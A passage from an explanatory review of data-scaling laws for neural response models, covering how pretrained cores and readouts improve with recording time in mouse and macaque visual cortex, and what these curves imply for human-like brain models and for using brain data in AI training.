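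If C is the highest FEVE that a given core allows, the law becomes

FEVE = C · σ(a log t + b log C + c)

The first C lowers the ceiling, and the term b log C delays learning. The formula has three free parameters (a, b and c) and fitted the simulated scores almost perfectly.

The formula suggests a way to measure a core's quality, which is to freeze the core, fit readouts with increasing amounts of data, and estimate where the curve will level off. But the estimate depends on the noise correction, because an error in that correction also multiplies the entire curve. A laboratory that overestimates how much of its neurons' activity is repeatable will underestimate its core's quality.

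The law also shows a weakness in the projections of 3, 8 and 26 hours, which come from a curve that has no C and so must eventually reach 100%. If the best available core for mouse V1 had a ceiling of 75%, no amount of recording from a neuron would bring its model to 80%. The projections are therefore valid only if the cores are already good enough or improve along the way.

### How fast the core improves

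Mineault and colleagues used results from mouse V1 to find out how the ceiling depends on data. In *Generalization in Data-Driven Models of Primary Visual Cortex*, Lurz and colleagues (2021) had trained a core on thousands of neurons from several mice and transferred it to another mouse. The transferred core predicted that mouse's neurons 12% better than a model trained directly on them, and matched that model's performance with 40% of the data.

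Lurz and colleagues also compared several frozen cores, some better suited to mouse V1 than others, while varying the data for the readouts. The flawed-core simulation imitates this setup, and the same formula fitted the real scores with an R² of 0.997.

In another experiment they had trained the core and the readouts together on increasing amounts of data. For this case Mineault and colleagues assumed that the ceiling follows a sigmoid of its own:

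C = σ(a_core log(t · n) + c_core)

where n is the number of neurons. Time and neurons appear as a product because every neuron contributes to the core, whereas a readout learns only from its own neuron. The complete law has five free parameters, and it fitted with an R² of 0.996. The estimated slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core.

The readout slope is close to 1, the slope for linear regression. The core slope may be much lower because many neurons carry overlapping information. Willeke and colleagues suggest this explanation for why OmniMouse was already accurate with about 60,000 neurons from eight mice. If so, adding another neuron from the same area gives the core little new information to learn from.

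### What each improvement costs

The slopes translate directly into amounts of data. Raising either term from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies its odds by four, which requires

4^(1/slope)

times as much data. For the readout this is 4^(1/1.13), or about 3.4 times as much. For the core it is 4^(1/0.15), or about 10,300 times.

These figures assume natural logarithms. The paper does not state the base, but the regression formula in its appendix is correct only with natural logarithms, and using them also puts the measured readout slope close to the theoretical one. With base-10 logarithms, the multipliers would be 17 and about 1.7 billion.

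A made-up example shows how the two terms combine. Suppose a model starts with a core ceiling of 0.5 and a readout term of 0.5, for a FEVE of 0.25. (The table leaves out the b term, whose fitted value Mineault and colleagues don't give in the text. Including it would make a better core somewhat more valuable.)

| Change | Core ceiling | Readout term | FEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
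| 3.4 times as much data from the new animal | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3.4 times as much pooled data | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 40 times as much pooled data | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10,300 times as much pooled data | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the first recording lasted 30 minutes, recording the new animal for another 72 minutes would help as much as multiplying the pooled data by 10,300. Multiplying the pooled data by 40, as in the OmniMouse experiment, would give less than half of that gain.

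### Fast adaptation and slow gains from pooling

The law can explain why a pretrained core saves so much time with a new animal even though enlarging the pool further does little. Suppose a core trained on one animal has a ceiling of 1/3. A pool 100 times as large doubles the odds (100^0.15 is almost exactly 2), so the ceiling rises to 1/2. That is a modest return on a hundredfold increase, but it greatly changes how long the new animal has to be recorded:

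| Target FEVE | Readout term needed, pretrained core | Readout term needed, single-animal core | Extra data without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 times as much |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 5 times as much |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | Impossible | No amount is enough |

A model with a low ceiling has to learn its readout almost perfectly to reach a score that a model with a higher ceiling reaches easily. The last stretch towards a ceiling is the slowest, so a small difference between ceilings becomes a large difference in recording time. (A core trained on the new animal alone would also improve as the recording got longer, but at a slope of 0.15 this hardly changes the comparison.)

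The savings measured on real data are of similar size. The core that Wang and colleagues trained on eight mice cut the amount of film a new mouse had to watch by at least half. Mineault and colleagues quote a larger saving from the same project, 16 minutes instead of 76. The published result closest to those figures comes from a test on striped patches, which the model had never trained on, so the fivefold saving shouldn't be taken as typical for natural film.

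The letter t stands for two quantities in the formula, and researchers have to separate them when they apply the law to a new animal. In the readout term, t is the time recorded from the new animal, and in the core term it is the time recorded from the pool. In the data from Lurz and colleagues, the two grew together because the same recordings trained both the readout and the core. The slope of 0.15 therefore comes from a single experiment in which nobody varied the two independently over a wide range of pool sizes.

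### How far the fit can be trusted

An R² of 0.996 isn't conclusive here because it is easy to obtain. Learning curves are smooth and always rise, so almost any flexible formula will follow a few points closely, and this one has five free parameters. Mineault and colleagues also fitted the full law to only one dataset, from one brain area in one species, and didn't test it on data left out of the fit.

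The core slope matters most for extrapolation, and the multiplier is extremely sensitive to it:

| Core slope | Extra data to raise the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | About 1,000,000 times |
| 0.15 | About 10,300 times |
| 0.20 | About 1,000 times |

The paper gives no margin of error for the slope. Because the slope is rounded to two decimal places, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7,700 to 14,200, even without other sources of error. The estimate of 10,300 therefore suggests only that improving the core takes several orders of magnitude more data than improving a readout.

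The choice of curve is also uncertain, and other researchers have used different ones. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026), which studies scalp recordings, uses the form common for language models, in which the loss falls towards a fixed floor as a power of the amount of data. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) uses a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data. In that study, researchers fine-tuned language models on fMRI (brain scans that track blood flow) from people listening to stories, then used the models to predict signals from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The predictions improved with the number of stories at 176 of 219 electrodes that responded to language.

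All these curves look alike over a short range. Suppose a model has a FEVE of 0.5 after one hour of data and 0.6 after two. Each of the following curves passes exactly through both points:

| Curve | Hours to reach 0.8 | Hours to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log time | 8 | 16 |
| Sigmoid in log time | 11 | 43 |
| Power law with no floor | 17 | 148 |
| Power law that levels off at 0.85 | 55 | Never |

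The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because it eventually passes 1. The sigmoid and the power law with no floor both approach 1 and differ mainly in how fast. Only measurements near the top could distinguish the four curves, and few neural datasets are large enough to provide them.

### Comparison with results from 2025 and 2026

The OmniMouse experiments allow a rough check, although their scores are single-trial correlations rather than FEVEs. The share of repeatable variance is fixed for the same neurons and the same film, so the ratio of two squared correlations is roughly the ratio of the corresponding FEVEs.

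The test on five new mice, in which the models predicted neural activity from film and behaviour, comes closest to the law's conditions. A frozen network pretrained on 323 sessions scored 0.313, and a network trained on the ten contest mice scored 0.295. The square of the first score is 13% higher than the square of the second. Under the law, about 32 times as much pooled data would multiply the odds of the ceiling by 1.7. That would raise a ceiling of 0.7 to 0.8, a gain of 14%, so the law fits if the smaller pool already had a ceiling of about 0.7, which nobody has measured. The two networks also differed in size, and the law cannot explain why the advantage disappeared when Willeke and colleagues averaged five models of each kind.

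The main OmniMouse scaling curve fits less well. When the 5-million-parameter model received the film and the activity of 256 neighbouring neurons, its correlation rose from 0.27 with eight sessions to 0.35 with 323, so the squared correlation rose by 68%. Under the law, it could rise by only 27% if the initial ceiling was 0.5, and by at most 74% if the ceiling was close to zero. The b term could increase these limits by an unknown amount.

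So pooling helped OmniMouse more than a core slope of 0.15 would predict. Part of the difference may be because its video network started from random weights and some of the test mice contributed extra sessions. The model also took the activity of neighbouring neurons as input, which the law doesn't cover. The core slope probably depends on the network as well as the brain, so a value fitted to networks from 2021 may not apply to a transformer.

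Another difficulty is that, under the law, a model with a better core has a higher ceiling and so stays ahead however long the new recording gets. In the NDT3 experiments on monkeys and people, however, models trained from scratch caught up after about 1.5 hours of data from the test task. These results don't directly contradict the law, because NDT3 decodes movement and fine-tuning changes the whole network, so local data can improve the core as well. But the law shouldn't be carried over from encoding to decoding without a new fit.

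The product t · n is probably the weakest part of the formula. It treats doubling the hours and doubling the neurons as equivalent, and gives neurons from a new animal no more weight than neurons from one already in the data. In the International Brain Laboratory recordings, training on five chosen sessions worked better for a given mouse than training on all 84, which no formula based only on the total amount of data could reproduce. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* cites a study by Bomatter and Gouk in which adding participants improved the models more than recording each participant for longer.

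Mineault and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that recording time, neurons, animals and the variety of stimuli could each have its own slope. Fitting those slopes would take an experiment that varies each factor separately. If variety had a much steeper slope than recording time, a laboratory could improve its core with far less than 10,300 times the data by recording more kinds of animal and stimulus instead of recording the same kinds for longer.

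## What the curves imply for a human-like model

Nobody has published a scaling curve for a human-like model trained on brain activity. Any estimate of how much data such a model would need has to start from curves for something else and add assumptions, and it depends mostly on those assumptions.

### Three targets

People who ask how much recording a brain model needs may have any of three targets in mind:

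- **Response prediction**: the model receives a picture or film and predicts how each neuron responds.
- **Activity generation**: the model produces the activity of a whole population for minutes or hours, using its own output as the input for the next step.
- **Human-like behaviour**: the model talks, decides and judges as a person would, including in situations that the recordings don't cover.

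Most of what researchers know about response prediction comes from the visual cortex of mice and macaques. Work in people has much lower resolution. *TRIBE* (2025) describes a model that predicts fMRI responses across the brain in people watching films. The model's noise-corrected correlation averaged 0.54. The paper calls this 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of explainable variance is the square of the correlation, about 30%. Mineault and colleagues point out that each fMRI measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and that very different models can fit such data equally well. Andreas Tolias, a senior researcher on both the digital-twin and OmniMouse projects, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that he expects digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain".

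For activity generation, the curves cover only very short periods. OmniMouse forecasts one second. Generating an hour would take 3,600 such steps, and errors in each would carry over into the next. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to weather, which nobody can forecast far ahead even with a very good model. They suggest judging long runs as climate scientists would, by whether the generated activity has the same overall statistics as real activity. For behaviour, they describe an "embodied Turing test" in which a judge decides whether a virtual animal acts like a real member of its species. Neither the OmniMouse nor the NDT3 scaling experiments used measures of this kind.

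None of the curves comes very close to measuring human-like behaviour. The closest are those for decoding running speed, pupil size or hand movement. To illustrate the difficulty, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. They call such a model a simulation, because it reproduces outputs without the internal causes, and reserve "emulation" for models that reproduce both. By that definition, a model described as a low-fidelity emulation might be only a simulation.

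*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) is more optimistic, and proposes that models trained only on prediction could behave indistinguishably from a living organism. Even if that is right in principle, it leaves open how accurate the predictions must be and how much recording that accuracy would require.

### Extending the OmniMouse line

The OmniMouse results show how quickly an extrapolation becomes unreliable. The 5-million-parameter model's single-trial correlation rose from 0.27 with 8 sessions to 0.35 with 323 when it predicted neurons from film and 256 neighbouring cells, or about 0.015 per doubling. How many sessions would it need to reach 0.5? The calculation assumes that:

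- 0.5 is a sensible goal. It is an arbitrary choice, and corresponds to 25% of single-trial variance.
- New sessions resemble the old ones in their mice, films, length and number of neurons.
- The network stays the same size and never becomes the limiting factor.
- The two printed scores are exact and determine the curve.

The simplest curve is a straight line in the logarithm of the number of sessions, n:

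r = 0.27 + 0.015 log₂(n / 8)

The remaining 0.15 takes ten doublings, or about 330,000 sessions. If these sessions are as long as the existing ones, that is very roughly 300,000 to 1 million hours of recording. With 128 numbers per neuron, the model would also need about 300 billion identity parameters.

But a straight line can't continue forever, because noise keeps even a perfect model's single-trial correlation below 1. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) derives this ceiling and shows that it doesn't depend on the number of trials. A more realistic curve therefore levels off at some ceiling C:

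r = C − B / n^α

Two points can't determine three unknowns, so C has to be assumed. B and α then follow from the two scores. Every curve in this table passes through both:

| Curve | Sessions to reach 0.40 | Sessions to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3,300 | 330,000 |
| Levels off at 0.71 | 5,100 | 6.7 million |
| Levels off at 0.55 | 7,600 | 1.3 billion |
| Levels off at 0.45 | 25,000 | Never |

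The curves' estimates of how many sessions are needed to reach a score of 0.40 differ by a factor of about eight. For 0.50, one curve never reaches the score, and the estimates from the others differ by a factor of 4,000. Rounding adds more uncertainty. Because the scores are printed to two decimals, the straight line alone is consistent with anything from about 125,000 to 1.2 million sessions.

The choice of task makes an even bigger difference. Forecasting without film is closer to activity generation, and on that task the same model improved only from 0.18 to 0.22. Extending that line to 0.5 gives more than 200 billion sessions, even with the most favourable rounding. This is not a credible estimate, especially since larger versions of OmniMouse forecast better. It mainly shows that extrapolation is unreliable when the slope is small and the target is far away.

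Curves can also bend upwards. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026) measured how well a model could use scalp EEG to identify what people were watching as the number of people in the training data grew. Scores hardly moved below about 50 people. Over the full range, up to 1,863 people, they rose by about 0.024 in correlation with each doubling and showed no sign of levelling off. Extrapolating from the smallest groups would therefore have underestimated the benefit of adding more people. Even so, the improved model chose correctly only about 8% of the time in a test with 101 candidates.

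### Multiplying 26 hours by 360 areas

A second calculation starts from the projection by Mineault and colleagues that a model needs about 26 hours of recording to explain 80% of the repeatable response of neurons in macaque V4. A widely used atlas divides the human cortex into 360 areas, 180 in each hemisphere. If every area needed as much data as macaque V4, the total would be

26 × 360 = 9,360 hours

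or about 9,400 hours, which is 13 months of continuous recording. That sounds achievable, but it rests on several assumptions:

- Human neurons are as easy to model as macaque neurons.
- Every area is as hard as V4. The projection for V1 was only 3 hours, so areas further from the eye may need far more than 26.
- Experimenters know what stimuli to use for each area. Pictures drive V4, but there is no equivalent set of stimuli for areas involved in planning or memory.
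- Laboratories record each area separately, and data from one area don't help with another.
- A sample of neurons can represent the whole area. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or more than 40 million per area, while a probe records at most a few thousand.

The total depends heavily on how much recording each area is assumed to need. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that, given a good shared core, two to three hours per neuron may be enough in visual areas. At three hours per area, the total falls to about 1,100 hours, not counting the recordings needed to train the core. They also suggest initializing the core for a higher area from that of a lower one, which would reduce the total further.

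Even if all the assumptions held, the result would be 360 separate models of how neurons respond to stimuli. The calculation doesn't cover how the areas influence each other, how learning changes a person's brain, or how activity continues when nothing new is happening on the screen.

FEVE also leaves out much of what a model of thought would need. A person who is shown the same photograph of a dog repeatedly might think about a childhood pet the first time and lunch the second. The neural activity behind those thoughts differs between showings, so it counts as noise in FEVE. A model could score 80% in every area of the cortex without predicting any of that activity. The 9,400 hours are therefore not even a rough estimate of the data needed for a model that thinks like a person.

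### Adapting to new people

Some hopes for a cheaper route don't depend on extrapolating these curves. The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* argues generally from the history of AI, in which large general-purpose models usually beat hand-designed ones given enough data and computing power. Its authors see no reason for neural data to be an exception, though they acknowledge that other researchers disagree about how to pursue large-scale AI for the brain.

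*WBE and DRL*, an essay on ways to train AI on brain data without copying a brain, predicts that a model trained on data from enough people could learn what brains have in common, then adapt quickly to anyone else. The mouse experiments offer some support, since a core trained on eight mice at least halved the recording needed from a new mouse.

However, the link that adapted quickly in those experiments was between new neurons and visual features the core had already learned. A model of a particular person would also need that person's memories, habits and opinions, which other people's recordings don't contain. Mineault and colleagues expect that personalised models and models that learn will need more data, but they say the amount is hard to forecast. In motor cortex, recordings from other monkeys added little even for simple reaching.

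One reply is that a human-like model doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular. *WBE and DRL* aims to model how brains work in general and treats each person as a variation on that. Such a model wouldn't need any particular person's memories, but it would still have to learn general human abilities. Experiments on sensory and motor cortex haven't tested whether it could learn them from neural recordings.

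Researchers also disagree about whether to record more people or record each person for longer. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* cites work on decoding images from brain signals in which the amount of data per person seemed to matter more than the number of people. But *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* notes that the largest group in that work had 48 people, which is within the range where its own curve was almost flat. The earlier work may therefore have included too few people to detect the benefit of adding more.

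### Better decoding of behaviour

Willeke and colleagues found that additional sessions improved decoding more than they improved predictions of neural activity, and saw no levelling off. If the trend continued, models might eventually decode much more complicated behaviour.

Decoding behaviour is a different problem from producing it, though. When OmniMouse decodes running speed, it uses activity from a mouse that has already decided to run. Even a perfect decoder would need a living mouse to supply that activity, whereas a human-like model has to make the decisions itself.

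The behaviour was also simple, and Willeke and colleagues don't know whether the approach would work for more complex behaviour. Decoding running speed more accurately shows little about how hard it would be to decode a plan or a judgment, let alone produce one.

### Sudden new abilities

Willeke and colleagues suggest that larger and richer datasets might give brain models qualitatively new capabilities. They argue that more data brings only modest gains in both brain and language modeling, but that in language models small improvements led to sudden new abilities.

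*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the evidence for this. In 2022, Jason Wei and others described "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models do no better than chance but models above a certain size suddenly do well. Multi-step reasoning is one example. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and others argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how this can happen with a score that rises steadily with scale s:

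z = a log s + b

If a benchmark counts a success only when z passes a threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though z changes smoothly. Problems with many steps behave similarly. If a model must get ten steps right in a row, it solves 11% of the problems at 80% accuracy per step and 60% at 95%.

This explanation doesn't settle the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still rose above chance only after the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

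Under either account, a brain model's abilities could still improve suddenly with scale. A simulated animal might have to get a long series of movements right, so small gains in accuracy could make a large difference to whether it succeeds. But neither account helps researchers estimate how much data this would require. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that such abilities are difficult to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers would expect a smooth OmniMouse curve whether or not a jump would eventually follow.

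The analogy with language models is also weak because of what the data contain. Language models learned to translate and do arithmetic from text with many examples of both. More OmniMouse recordings might reveal something unexpected about mouse vision, but they contain no examples of human reasoning for a model to learn from.

### Starting from a capable AI model

A model that already speaks and reasons wouldn't have to learn those abilities from brain data, which would only have to make it more human-like. *WBE and DRL* proposes using recordings this way, as side information for ordinary AI training. It suggests that they could be most useful where people find it hard to label the right answer, such as moral judgments or feelings of fairness. It also acknowledges that a simpler method with more ordinary data would usually work better.

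Mineault and colleagues list several small experiments with encouraging results, in which researchers trained image classifiers partly to match neural responses. One experiment used about 8,000 neurons from mouse V1 and improved accuracy on noisy pictures by 22.5% for one network and 12.9% for another. However, nobody has a good theory of why the neural data help. The most successful defence against deliberately misleading images is still to train on such images directly.

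Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested whether more capable vision models are also more brain-like. The EPFL group compared more than 600 models with eight datasets of responses recorded from macaques and people. They showed each model the same pictures the subjects saw and fitted a linear readout from its internal features to the recorded responses. They then measured the noise-corrected correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new pictures, which they call alignment.

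Alignment rose as models trained on more pictures, then levelled off on every type of recording. Very different designs ended up at similar levels. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, also found a plateau and estimated that extra computing should go mostly to data. Its formula implies that with ten times the computation, developers should use a model twice as large and about five times as many pictures, which are ordinary images with no brain recordings attached.

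Gokce and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the models on brain recordings, alternating them with labelled pictures to preserve the models' ability to classify. For a small vision transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other models also gained alignment and lost accuracy. The gains were very small, but they usually carried over to other datasets and grew with the amount of neural data, so brain recordings provided a benefit that more pictures hadn't.

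The largest improvements came from using more recordings to fit the readouts. This agrees with the earlier estimate that readouts improve much faster with data than cores do. A rising alignment score may therefore reflect a better mapping between model and brain, with no change in the model itself.

The plateau may not apply to language models. Gokce and colleagues used only still pictures and mostly ignored the timing of responses. Willeke and colleagues cite Richard Antonello and others, who found no such plateau when predicting fMRI responses to language and sound.

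### How many labels a brain recording is worth

In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) examined the same hope mathematically, asking how many extra labelled examples a developer would need to match the benefit of a given amount of brain data.

In their model, a learner must predict a task's answer from an input with many dimensions, such as the pixels of a picture. The brain represents a smaller number of features of that input, and recordings give noisy measurements of those features. The learner first uses the recordings to estimate which features the brain represents, then learns the task with a penalty for using any other features.

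The exchange rate ρ is the number of labelled examples that each brain sample replaces. When there are many labelled examples, it is approximately

ρ = (1 − d_brain / d_input) · σ² / (δ + n · m² / (d_input − d_brain))

Here d_input and d_brain are the dimensions of the input and the recorded brain features, σ² is the noise in the task labels, and n is the number of brain samples. The misalignment m measures how much the task depends on features missing from the recordings, and δ reflects how hard the useful brain features are to learn. Brain data help most when the task is noisy, the brain features are few and easy to learn, and the task depends little on anything outside them.

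Because n appears in the denominator, each additional brain sample is worth less than the last. The total value, n times ρ, approaches a limit:

maximum value = σ² (d_input − d_brain)² / (d_input · m²)

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simplified fMRI experiment, using settings they chose to favour brain data. The experiment has 4,096 input dimensions and 410 brain features, m is 0.05, and the noise settings imply σ² = 15. These values give a limit of about 20 million labelled examples. That would be valuable to a developer with few labels, but one who already had 2 billion would save only about 1% of them, even with unlimited brain recordings.

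Cost further limits when brain data is worth collecting. In one example, it stops being worthwhile once a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label. Below that ratio, the best plan is to collect a limited amount of brain data and spend the rest of the budget on labels.

They also found that the benefit comes from features the brain ignores. Brain data help more than usual when new inputs differ from the training data mainly in those features, which may explain some of the reported gains in robustness. When the inputs differ in features the brain responds to, the benefit disappears as the datasets grow, and for some deliberately chosen inputs brain data make the model worse. Even recordings unrelated to the task can help slightly, because the penalty discourages overfitting. Experimenters therefore need a control with mismatched recordings before they credit an improvement to the brain.

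The theory describes a linear model, but real brains and AI systems are not linear. It also predicts error on a task, which isn't the same as being human-like. Still, it implies that brain data would add little to a capable AI model, because such a model has usually trained on an enormous amount of ordinary data. The best remaining use for brain data is in judgments that are hard to label, as *WBE and DRL* suggested. Brain recordings would help with these only if they captured the relevant features clearly, and Lewis and colleagues did not test that on real data.

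### An unknown return on added data

Brain emulation researchers don't claim to know how much additional recordings would improve models either. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, but lists the amount and quality of data needed for a given improvement as a critical unknown. The summary recommends answering this question in animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, before attempting mammals. It estimates that the small-animal project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

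The capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to the summary's estimate. At that rate, the thousandfold increase from the straight-line OmniMouse example would take about 43 years, although laboratories could reach it sooner by running more experiments in parallel.

More recordings of the same kind might not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third cell may be driving both. A model could predict their activity equally well under either explanation, and a longer recording wouldn't necessarily separate them. An experimenter who stimulated one of the neurons and watched the other could find out much sooner which explanation is right.
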